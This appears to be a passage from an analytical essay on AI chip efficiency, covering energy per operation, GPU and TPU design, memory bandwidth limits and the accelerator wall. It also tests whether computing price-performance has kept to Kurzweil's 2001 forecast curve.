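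### Why neural networks suit parallel hardware

A neural network turns one list of numbers into the next by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, the values that training adjusts. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and produces a million sums, none of which depends on another, so a chip can compute as many of them at once as it has room for. The order of the work is also fixed, so the chip needs no circuits to predict which instruction comes next.

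Amdahl's law hardly limits such work. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that three quarters of the workloads tested reached 99% of the ideal speed-up on about 3,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If the problem size stayed constant, only about three millionths of the work was sequential.

Each number in the matrix example is also used in 1,000 multiplications, so a chip that stores it nearby avoids fetching it 999 more times. This saves a great deal of energy, as figures from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz show. Hennessy (2026) lists them in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*.

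| Operation | Energy, picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit multiplication (floating point) | 1.1 |
| 32-bit multiplication (floating point) | 3.7 |
| Access to the registers, a core's smallest memory | 6 |
| Access to the nearest cache | 10 |
| Control of one instruction in a fast CPU | 20–40 |
| Access to the largest cache | 100 |
| Access to off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

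In chips from an older manufacturing generation, controlling one instruction took about as much energy as a thousand 8-bit additions, and one access to off-chip memory took as much as at least 40,000 additions. The absolute energy values are lower today.

Most of the energy used to access memory goes to moving data. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) says that reading a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit and 50 from a large memory spread across the chip. The large memory is made of the same small blocks, so the other 45 picojoules go to carrying the address to the block and the data back.

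### How GPUs and TPUs save energy

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units and runs its instructions without guessing ahead, so control takes much less energy than in a CPU. But fetching an instruction and its data still takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as the single multiplication and addition that follow. Nvidia reduced this overhead by adding instructions that each do more work. The last column below shows the 30 picojoules as a share of each instruction's total energy.

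| Instruction | Calculations | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 83% |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices, 16-bit | 128 | 110 | 21% |
| Matrix product, 8-bit | not given | 160 | 16% |

The energy per calculation falls from about 16 picojoules in the first row to 1.1 in the third. Dally puts the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%. Removing it would therefore raise efficiency by only an eighth.

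Google's TPU goes further with a systolic array, a design from the 1970s that computer architects had largely forgotten. The array is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. In the simplest version, every cell holds one weight. The input numbers enter at one side and move across by one cell each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the number by its weight, adds the result to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip can therefore use a number in 256 multiplications after reading it from memory once. Jouppi estimates that the array reuses data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold.

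Control circuits take up 2% of the second TPU's area, compared with 30% of an Intel core from the same period. Arithmetic takes up 39% of the TPU and 21% of the Intel core. The extra area for arithmetic therefore gives less than a twofold gain, and most of the TPU's advantage comes from using smaller multipliers and keeping them supplied with data. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* by Dally, Turakhia and Han gives designers the rule that "arithmetic is free and global memory is expensive."

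### Where Nvidia's thousand-fold gain came from

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, divided a thousand-fold gain over ten years into four factors. A year later he extended the account to the B200, which is 5,000 times as fast as the 2012 chip.

| Source of the gain | To the H100 (2023 account) | To the B200 (2024 account) | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 32 | Not for long |
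| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | Hardly |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | Slowly |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 | Perhaps |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | – | 2 | Yes, with more silicon and power |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

The breakdown is approximate. Dally also reports a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which means the B200 uses about four times as much power as the 2012 chip. Without the second piece of silicon, his factors multiply to 2,400, about twice the efficiency gain, so some of what he credits to design must come from higher power.

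A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Horowitz's figures fit this rule, with a 32-bit whole-number multiplication taking 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one taking 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. Nvidia reduced precision from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. To preserve accuracy, Nvidia gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which brings the size to 4.5 bits per number. It also cuts off rare extreme values so that the 16 available values cover the range where most numbers lie. With the best cut-off, according to Dally, four bits are almost as accurate as six.

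Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit per number. Dally expects to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and notes that some codes need less than one bit per symbol on average. Such codes save storage and data traffic, but the chip still has to do the arithmetic. He concedes that the next step will be harder than the one from 32 bits to 16.

**Sparsity.** Many weights in a trained network are close to zero. Engineers set the smallest two in every group of four to zero, retrain the network so that the others compensate, and store only the remaining weights and their positions. The regular pattern lets the chip skip the zeros without disrupting the timing of its calculations, at up to twice the speed. Dally published the idea of removing weights in 2015 and spent several years on irregular versions that worked badly in hardware. The gain can be less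 than twofold. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 50,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second with sparsity and 35,000 trillion without, a factor of 1.4. Removing more weights could bring further gains if the networks stay accurate.

Dally found that the move from 28- to 4-nanometre manufacturing gave only a threefold gain in performance per watt, not the sevenfold improvement suggested by the names of those generations. The spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

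*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similar result by modelling AI workloads. By its estimate, going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, but a language model runs at most 2.9 times as fast. About a quarter of the original running time depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory, and better transistors don't raise that rate. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres gives a total speedup of only 1.45 times.

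**Size and power.** The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each as large as the printing equipment allows. More pieces could be added, but each would cost as much as the last, so adding silicon does little to increase the number of calculations a dollar buys. Higher power has a similar drawback. The H100 in Dally's slides uses 700 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about 1,800 watts for Rubin, and its *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a later increase to 2,300 watts.

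From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed without sparsity rose fourfold in 16-bit arithmetic and almost ninefold in 8-bit. Per watt of rated power, the gains are only 1.2- to 1.6-fold in 16-bit and 2.7- to 3.4-fold in 8-bit. Rated power is a rough guide to what a chip draws in any one format, and the 16-bit figure understates the engineering progress because Nvidia has given priority to 4-bit arithmetic. Still, users who can't reduce precision gain little per watt.

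Better software adds further gains on the same hardware. After Nvidia had six months to tune its programs for the H100, the chip ran standard AI tests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. These gains don't show up in a chip's specified peak speed, and they end once a program uses most of what the chip can do.

### The memory bandwidth gap

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed on Google's chips. The last column below shows how many calculations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

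| Chip | 16-bit calculations per second, trillions | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Calculations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 600 | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 224 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | 312 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 294 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 19,200 | 208 |

From Google's TPU v2 to v7, arithmetic became 50 times as fast but memory bandwidth grew only 12-fold, so a program now has to use each byte about four times as often to keep the chip busy. From Nvidia's H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose faster than 16-bit arithmetic but more slowly than 8-bit arithmetic. To stay busy with 8-bit work, the H100 needed about 590 calculations per byte, and Rubin needs about 910.

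Bandwidth matters most when a language model writes its answer. The model can process all the words of the user's question together, using each weight many times. But it produces the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read every weight again for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one calculation per byte it reads. At that rate, a TPU v7 serving a single user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

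Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. This raises total output but not the speed each user sees. A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights takes up 50 gigabytes, which Rubin can read about 380 times a second. If each reading yields one token per user, no user can get more than about 380 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Dividing the model among several GPUs raises this limit but adds communication delays. Dally says Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, reaches about 250 tokens a second per user and that the company would like 2,500 to 5,000.

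Rubin's changing specifications show how hard it is to raise memory bandwidth. Nvidia advertised 13 terabytes per second in 2025, then promised 22 at the launch in January 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis later heard that memory makers were struggling with the target, and it expected about 20. Nvidia now lists 19.2, which is still 2.4 times the B200's figure. Stacked memory made that bandwidth possible.

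*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that Google's next training chip, the TPU 8t, reads 6,528 gigabytes from memory each second, 11% less than the current v7, but performs 12,600 trillion 4-bit calculations in that time. The v7 performs at most about 4,600 trillion, in 8-bit arithmetic. The switch to 4 bits accounts for a factor of two in this 2.7-fold increase. Shorter numbers also need less bandwidth, because twice as many fit in each byte, but this saving ends once precision can't be reduced further.

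### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, the Princeton engineers Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) predicted that the gains from specialisation would run out. They argued that there are only so many ways to lay out a given calculation on a given number of transistors. Once designers have found the best ones, a specialised chip can improve only if its transistors do.

"The Accelerator Wall" (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its manufacturing generation, size, clock speed and power. It then divided each accelerator's actual gain by the gain the model attributed to more and better transistors. The quotient measures what designers added through specialisation.

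| Application | Gain in speed | Part due to specialisation | Further gain projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510-fold | 1.7-fold | 2- to 20-fold |
| Video decoding chips | 64-fold | None in the fastest chips | 3- to 130-fold |
| Computer games on GPUs | up to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 2.5-fold |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 9- to 24-fold | up to 6-fold | 2.1- to 3.4-fold |

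In Bitcoin mining, better transistors accounted for 307-fold of the 510-fold gain. That comparison covers only chips built for mining, the first of which were already far ahead of CPUs. Measured against a CPU, the gain was about 600,000-fold, and most of the gain from specialisation came in single jumps when miners switched to a new type of chip. A switch to accelerators therefore looks like a small version of one of Kurzweil's paradigms, with a large initial gain and then a return to the pace of transistor improvement.

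Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed in their projections that 5 nanometres would be the last generation, but manufacturers have since reached 3. The projected ranges are wide, such as 3- to 130-fold for video, because they come from two different curves, one straight and one that flattens. The data alone did not determine the limit, and Modis had the same difficulty with his ceilings.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's main finding fits AI chips poorly. In Dally's breakdown, manufacturing and the second piece of silicon account for a factor of six out of 4,800, which leaves 800 for specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute more of the gain to transistors, because their model also counts how many the chip has. If a 4-bit calculation doesn't count as equal to a 32-bit one, the factor of 800 shrinks to 25. Even 25 is well above sixfold, the largest gain they measured within one type of chip, though the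 change from CPUs to purpose-built Bitcoin chips brought a far larger gain.

They had allowed for this. Image recognition, with four years of data, was the only young field in their study and the only one in which designers clearly gained from specialisation without changing to a new type of chip. They expected its gains to level off as the methods matured. The gains from reducing instruction overhead have now levelled off, and those from reducing precision are close to doing so. But the method of calculation in AI can still change, whereas Bitcoin's rules fix the function that miners must compute.

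A specialised chip can also lose its advantage when the method changes. In his lecture, Dally gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that used a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to each other. A chip with the old form built into its circuits could not have benefited from it. *Defying Moore* is more hopeful about specialisation. It describes a design, Galileo, that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100 in the paper's simulations, although it uses the older 12-nanometre process. That would be a considerable gain without any advance in manufacturing, but it would be another that designers can make only once.

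### The cost of losing general-purpose progress

For half a century, most users could wait for a faster CPU. Their purchases paid for the next generation, and each better generation attracted more users. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in 2021 that this cycle had reversed. As CPUs improve more slowly, the users with the most to gain from specialised chips switch to them, which leaves less revenue for improving CPUs and gives other users a reason to switch too.

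Andrews gives estimates of how many chips a user must need for a specialised design to pay for itself in the university lecture *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*. The catch-up times follow from the growth rates.

| Advantage of the specialised chip | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 chips; CPUs catch up in 12 years | 15,000 chips; 60 years |
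| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 chips; 1.8 years | 81,000 chips; 9 years |

When CPUs improved quickly, a specialised chip with a twofold advantage was out of date almost as soon as it was ready. Slower progress gives its buyers nine years to recover the cost of the design, which makes many more projects worthwhile. The same slowdown makes CPUs harder to improve. Andrews reports that the cost of chip factories has risen 13% a year while the market has grown about 5%, and that fewer companies can now build the most advanced ones.

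Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to divide into a fast lane for users with suitable work and a large enough budget, and a slow lane for everyone else. AI is in the fast lane. A program that follows one long chain of decisions gains almost nothing from a matrix instruction, and a laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can't afford to design its own. Kurzweil's law concerns computing in general, so the gains of AI chips support it only to the extent that useful work can be done as matrix multiplication. Neural networks have greatly increased the share of useful work that can be done this way, which is a better defence of Kurzweil than the chips' peak speeds.

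AI chips are themselves becoming more specialised. Google's eighth generation has one chip for training and another, the TPU 8i, for running finished models. The TPU 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor and a different network. Each design has fewer buyers than a single shared design would, but this matters much less than it does for a small laboratory because the market for AI chips is so large.

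### Have designers harvested the easy gains?

In January 2026 Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, judged that the first decade of specialised architectures was nearly over, with "easy gains largely harvested". He noted that peak speed is the easiest quantity to keep raising and that speed per watt lags behind it. In his view, further progress requires designing new algorithms, models and architectures together with better technology.

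Designers of current chips agree about the diagnosis more than one might expect. Dally said in his lecture that "some of the easy things have been mined", but he saw room for several doublings from better number formats. Nvidia and Google also expect gains from packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and memory into one unit, and from designing whole racks as single computers.

The case for designing whole racks is that large models no longer fit on one chip, so the links between chips can delay the arithmetic. In Google's older network, each chip connects only to its neighbours on a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. With 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps to reach the farthest chip. The TPU 8i's network has more long-distance links, and a message needs at most seven steps. Gupta and Mugazambi state that this cuts delays by up to half in work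 that depends on communication, and that the new generation does up to twice as much work per watt. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* announces a TPU 8i Max with double the arithmetic and memory bandwidth, from twice the silicon in the same space.

Nvidia projects larger gains for its rack of 72 Rubin chips. Compared with the Blackwell rack, it expects training a large model to take a quarter as many GPUs and each megawatt to produce up to ten times as many tokens. Most of the saving in GPUs comes from the chip itself. One Rubin chip does 3.5 times as many 4-bit calculations in training as its predecessor, so everything else contributes a factor of about 1.1. The chip's arithmetic for running models rose only fivefold, and its power use rose too, so more than a factor of two in tokens per megawatt must come from memory, links and software. But these are Nvidia's own projections for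 one model with fast responses, where waiting for memory had slowed the older rack most.

Biology suggests that physics allows much more efficient computing. *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (Simonite, 2017) quotes Doug Burger, then an engineer at Microsoft, who pointed to how much a cockroach computes on very little energy and concluded that "we can have decades of scaling left in AI." Hennessy similarly compares the human brain, which uses 20 watts, with a data centre that uses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. These comparisons show that a more efficient machine is possible, but not how to build one with transistors.

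Dally's 2024 forecast is easier to check. He expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient, and better models to add another 10- to 100-fold. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold in 12 years, doubling every 14 months. At that pace, hardware would achieve the tenfold gain in about four years, by late 2028. After that, chips could keep improving at the same rate only by using a source of efficiency he didn't list.

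## Has the price-performance of computing stayed on Kurzweil's curve?

Kurzweil measures computing by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, so more efficient chips help his case only if they also make computing cheaper. By that measure, computing has kept improving exponentially, but it is far below the curve he published in 2001, and its growth rate has not risen as that curve requires.

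### What the formula predicts

Kurzweil's formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the inner exponent is 1.23. Raising 3.4 to that power gives 4.505, multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so the forecast is 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16. The same steps give about 1.1 × 10^17 for 2026. The curve rises tenfold in those three years, and its doubling time shortens from 10.9 months to 10.5.

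The curve reaches 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil's 2001 figure for a human brain, late in 2023, in line with the date he gave. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, keeps the formula and the date but halves the brain estimate to 10^16. It also gives 10^19 for a simulation that includes the complex behaviour of every neuron and connection. The curve reaches that figure in about 2031.

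The main text of Kurzweil's 2005 book gave a later date than the formula in its appendix. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula reaches that level by the end of 2025.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023 and 2025

The 2023 forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, which defends Kurzweil's curve, lists prices and peak speeds for several chips, and readers added more in their replies. The last column below shows how many times higher the formula's forecast for 2023 is than each chip's price-performance.

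| Chip and price | Type of calculation | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Forecast divided by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, $30,603 | 32-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 4,900 |
| Nvidia H100, $30,603 | 16-bit | 3.2 × 10^13 | 330 |
| Nvidia H100, $30,603 | 8-bit | 6.5 × 10^13 | 170 |
| Nvidia H100, $30,603 | 8-bit with sparsity | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83 |
| AMD RX 7600, $270 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135 |
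| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit with sparsity | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 |

At 8-bit precision with sparsity, the H100's price-performance was about one-eightieth of the forecast. The curve had passed the H100's level around the start of 2017, so by this comparison computing was six years behind. At the recent growth rate for AI chips, 49% a year, the 80-fold gain needed to reach that forecast would take 11 years, and the curve would keep rising in the meantime.

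The RX 7600 and RTX 4090, graphics cards for computer games, come much closer to the curve because they are much cheaper, but peak speed doesn't account for the memory and the links between chips that large AI models need.

For newer chips, Epoch AI counts bit-operations, or the number of calculations multiplied by the bits in each number. Dividing its figures by eight gives the equivalent in 8-bit calculations without sparsity. In 2025, $1,000 bought 7.6 × 10^13 of these per second on an H100, 1.8 × 10^14 on Nvidia's newer GB300 and 4.5 × 10^14 on Google's TPU v6e. The formula's forecast for that year, 5 × 10^16, was about 660, 280 and 110 times higher, respectively. On the same basis, the gap for Nvidia's best chip widened from 170 times in 2023, when that chip was the H100, to about 280 times in 2025.

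Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, performs 5 × 10^16 4-bit calculations per second with sparsity, the most favourable way to count its speed. It would have to sell for about $450 to be on Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's older H100 still cost about $26,000 in 2025, and even at that price Rubin's price-performance would be almost 60 times below the forecast.

### How much the method of counting matters

**Precision and sparsity.** The H100's result varies 60-fold with the type of calculation, and sparsity accounts for a factor of two. Kurzweil's projection assumes the simple arithmetic of neural networks, so 8-bit calculations are a fairer test than 32-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout and warns that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. Using 4-bit calculations is harder to justify because they can make a model's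 answers worse, as SemiAnalysis found when it compared 4-bit with 8-bit models on Nvidia's chips.

Kurzweil used constant dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 70% between 2001 and 2023, so $1,000 in 2001 money buys 1.7 times as much hardware as the table shows. With this adjustment, even the best result in the table, the RTX 4090 with sparsity, is about one-eighth of the forecast.

In the third quarter of 2025, the best AI chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offered 18 times as much computing per dollar as the worst, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. At 49% a year, an 18-fold gain takes more than seven years, so using a different kind of chip for each year can greatly change the trend on a chart.

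Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at the market price, which includes a large profit. One commenter on the forum post estimates that an H100 costs about $3,500 to make, which would bring the chip within a factor of ten of the curve. Another objects that this figure may leave out packaging and testing, and doesn't cover research. According to the same commenter, Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024. If it had given up all that profit, its customers would have got 2.2 times as much computing per dollar. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, made only $0.4 billion on $23 billion, so it had little room to cut prices.

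Kurzweil's measure uses the purchase price of a machine, but many users rent. AI Impacts found that in 2015 cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other forms. Rental prices also depend on how heavily the owner uses the hardware. The economist William Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year in calculating the cost of computing. A machine that runs around the clock spreads its purchase price over more than four times as many hours, so electricity, which the purchase price doesn't include, becomes a larger part of the cost.

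Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. SemiAnalysis measured up to 50% more performance per dollar on Google's TPU v7 than on Nvidia's B200 and B300 when all three ran models in 8-bit arithmetic.

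These choices can change a single result by a factor of ten or more. They affect the growth rate less, as long as the method stays the same from year to year.

### What other records show

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long records. Nordhaus went back a century and a half and converted each machine's speed into standard operations. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a large set of processor prices, and Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended an older series to 2014.

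Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched SPEC test results for more recent processors with the prices of individual chips. They label the yearly falls in cost as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so their "19.5%" for 2000 to 2005 means that a dollar bought 57% more computing each year. The table converts all these results into doubling times.

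| Source | What a dollar buys | Period | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 1940–2001 | 1.6 |
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 1980–2001 | 1.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions | 1940s–2000s | 1.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions | 2000–2014 | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | 32-bit calculations, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPU test performance | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
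| Coyle and Hampton | CPU test performance | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPU test performance | 2015–2022 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 32-bit calculations on GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 32-bit calculations on GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | Bit-operations on AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |
| Kurzweil's formula | Calculations | 2023 | 0.9 |

No series since 2005 has a doubling time as short as that of Kurzweil's formula. Nordhaus found growth of about 80% a year after 1980 but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s. Kurzweil therefore wrote his essay at the end of an unusually fast period, and his formula assumed growth would accelerate further.

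The 21-year figure for CPUs exaggerates the slowdown. It is an average of four tests, and on one of them, which measures the speed of single floating-point tasks, computing became about 15% more expensive each year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work raised the price of suitable chips, and that shortages during the pandemic may have made this worse. Without that test, the average doubling time is about eight years. In their CPU data, the doubling time had already more than doubled after 2005, although they conclude that progress slowed only from the mid-2010s.

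The apparent recovery to a doubling time of 1.7 years comes partly from a change in what is measured. The older GPU figures count only 32-bit calculations, whereas Epoch AI's figures include the low-precision circuits that Nvidia and Google have improved most. Epoch AI's estimate has also risen. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, put the doubling time at 2.6 years. The current figure of 49% a year, which Epoch AI still used in November 2026, depends heavily on one new generation of Nvidia chips. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, after a gain of 23% the year before.

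However, a longer comparison gives the same rate, a doubling every 1.7 years. The gain from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300 of 2025 was 37-fold, whereas Kurzweil's formula predicts about 770-fold over those nine years.

Part of the gap existed when the forecast began. By Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures, $1,000 bought about 2 × 10^8 instructions per second in 2000, while the formula gave 2.5 × 10^9 calculations. The formula was 12 times too high for ordinary computing that year and 26 times too high by 2014. Kurzweil had assumed that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. That could explain the gap in 2000, but not why it grew.

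### Do short series miss the next paradigm?

Kurzweil's defenders reply that these records are too short. Some have extended his chart into the 2020s with GPUs and custom AI chips, which they count as new paradigms in the same long trend. The forum post argues that doubling times of two or three years describe only the GPU paradigm, which follows its own S-curve, and that forecasters should use the whole record since 1900. Its author fitted a curve much like Kurzweil's, with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and added the RX 7600 as evidence that the trend continued.

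For 32-bit calculations, that card's price-performance is less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023. It can still look close to the trend on a chart because the curve rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a gap of two powers of ten takes up only a tenth of the height. A chart on this scale can show that growth has been exponential for a century, but it doesn't show clearly whether growth has slowed in the past decade.

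A series covering only GPUs cannot show the gain from replacing them, as the post says. But Epoch AI's series includes custom chips from Google and Amazon, and its doubling time is still almost twice as long as the formula's.

The post also forecast that price-performance would improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030 if the accelerating curve held, and about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil's own formula gives about 260-fold. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, while the formula predicts about an eightfold gain over that period. Continuing at the observed pace would give about a tenfold gain by 2030, and the fitted rate of 49% a year would give about 16-fold. A new paradigm could still close the gap, but it would have to deliver most of the predicted improvement in about four years.

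Several respondents challenged the idea of an accelerating curve. One cited physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The post's author answered that prices can fall through mass production even if the hardware doesn't improve. So far this effect has been small for AI chips. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, even though sales soared.

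Another reply asked for a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. Besides rising spending on computers, Kurzweil's 2005 appendix offers a network effect, in which a larger body of knowledge makes each part of it more productive. If W is knowledge, his equation is

dW/dt = W + W · ln W

Its solution has an exponential inside the exponent, as Kurzweil's formula does. He justifies the logarithm by analogy with the internet, where he estimates that the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. The analogy makes acceleration plausible, but he gives no measurement of the effect for knowledge about computers.

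### Kurzweil's update of 2024

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. He presents this as on schedule, but his 2001 formula predicts about a 220,000-fold gain over the same period, roughly 20 times what he reports.

In Science Friday's interview about the book, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil gives the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.35 × 10^14 per $1,000, about the same as the H100 with sparsity and one-eightieth of the formula's forecast for 2023. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he cites a new Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

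Kurzweil also lowered the target. He told Science Friday that matching a human would take "about a trillion calculations per second" and that he expected this in 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, like the figure he had just given, $1,000 would need to buy 10^15 calculations per second, a twentieth of his 2001 estimate for the brain. If he meant a trillion in total, $1,000 already buys far more.

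One reply to the forum post gives an independent reason to lower the estimate, arguing that a connection between neurons does fewer than 10 useful calculations per second, not 200. With Kurzweil's numbers of neurons and connections, 10 per second gives 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. The GB300 offered 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second per $1,000 in 2025, so at 49% growth a year, $1,000 would buy 10^15 in about 2030. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is therefore reasonable with the lower target. The lower target doesn't make the 2001 curve any more accurate, because the curve predicts how much speed money will buy, regardless of how much a brain needs.

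### Still exponential, but not accelerating

Kurzweil's own numbers allow a separate test of the two claims, because they include a value for 1939 (0.000007 calculations per second per dollar), a recent value and the gain since 2005.

| Period | Doubling time in Kurzweil's data, years | Doubling time implied by his formula, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2005–2023 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

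Kurzweil's data support continued exponential growth. Price-performance doubled at least as fast after Dennard scaling ended as it had on average before, and Epoch AI's broader data for AI chips show a doubling time of 1.7 years. This growth applies only to the best machines and to work that suits them.

The evidence for acceleration is weak. The doubling time in Kurzweil's data fell from 1.6 to 1.3 years, but the latest machine on his chart is a Google computer, and Google's AI chips run fastest on low-precision numbers. If the 2005 figure refers to 32-bit calculations and the 2023 figure to 8-bit ones, a factor of four in the 11,200-fold gain comes from shorter numbers. Without that factor, the doubling time after 2005 would be 1.6 years, the same as before. In the interview, Kurzweil calls the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time.

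Another record, Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware for a given speed, suggests that growth has slowed. A former chip designer who replied to the forum post used the list to show that a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next nine, and the one after that eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then to 1.7. AI Impacts called an earlier version of the list dubious because it could not confirm the 2015 entry, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

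The difference between steady and accelerating growth matters more to Kurzweil's dates each year. At a steady 49% a year, his cautious forecast of 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s would come true only around 2040. The 2 × 10^16 he originally expected around 2023 would come between 2035 and 2037, depending on whether the projection starts from Google's TPU v6e or Nvidia's GB300.

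## Did the new paradigm that Kurzweil expected arrive?

In 2001 Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious successor to Moore's law, since chips were flat and the brain is three-dimensional. He expected engineers to build them once transistors stopped shrinking, some time in the 2010s. He named carbon nanotubes, stacked silicon, and optical, DNA and quantum computing as technologies that could keep computing power growing. Stacked memory is now in mass production, but processors still calculate in essentially a single layer of silicon transistors.

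| Technology | State by 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked main memory | Mass production | AI accelerators |
| Layered flash memory | Mass production | Data storage |
| Cache bonded to a processor | Commercial product | Desktop and server processors |
| Several layers of fast logic on one chip | Laboratory | Research |
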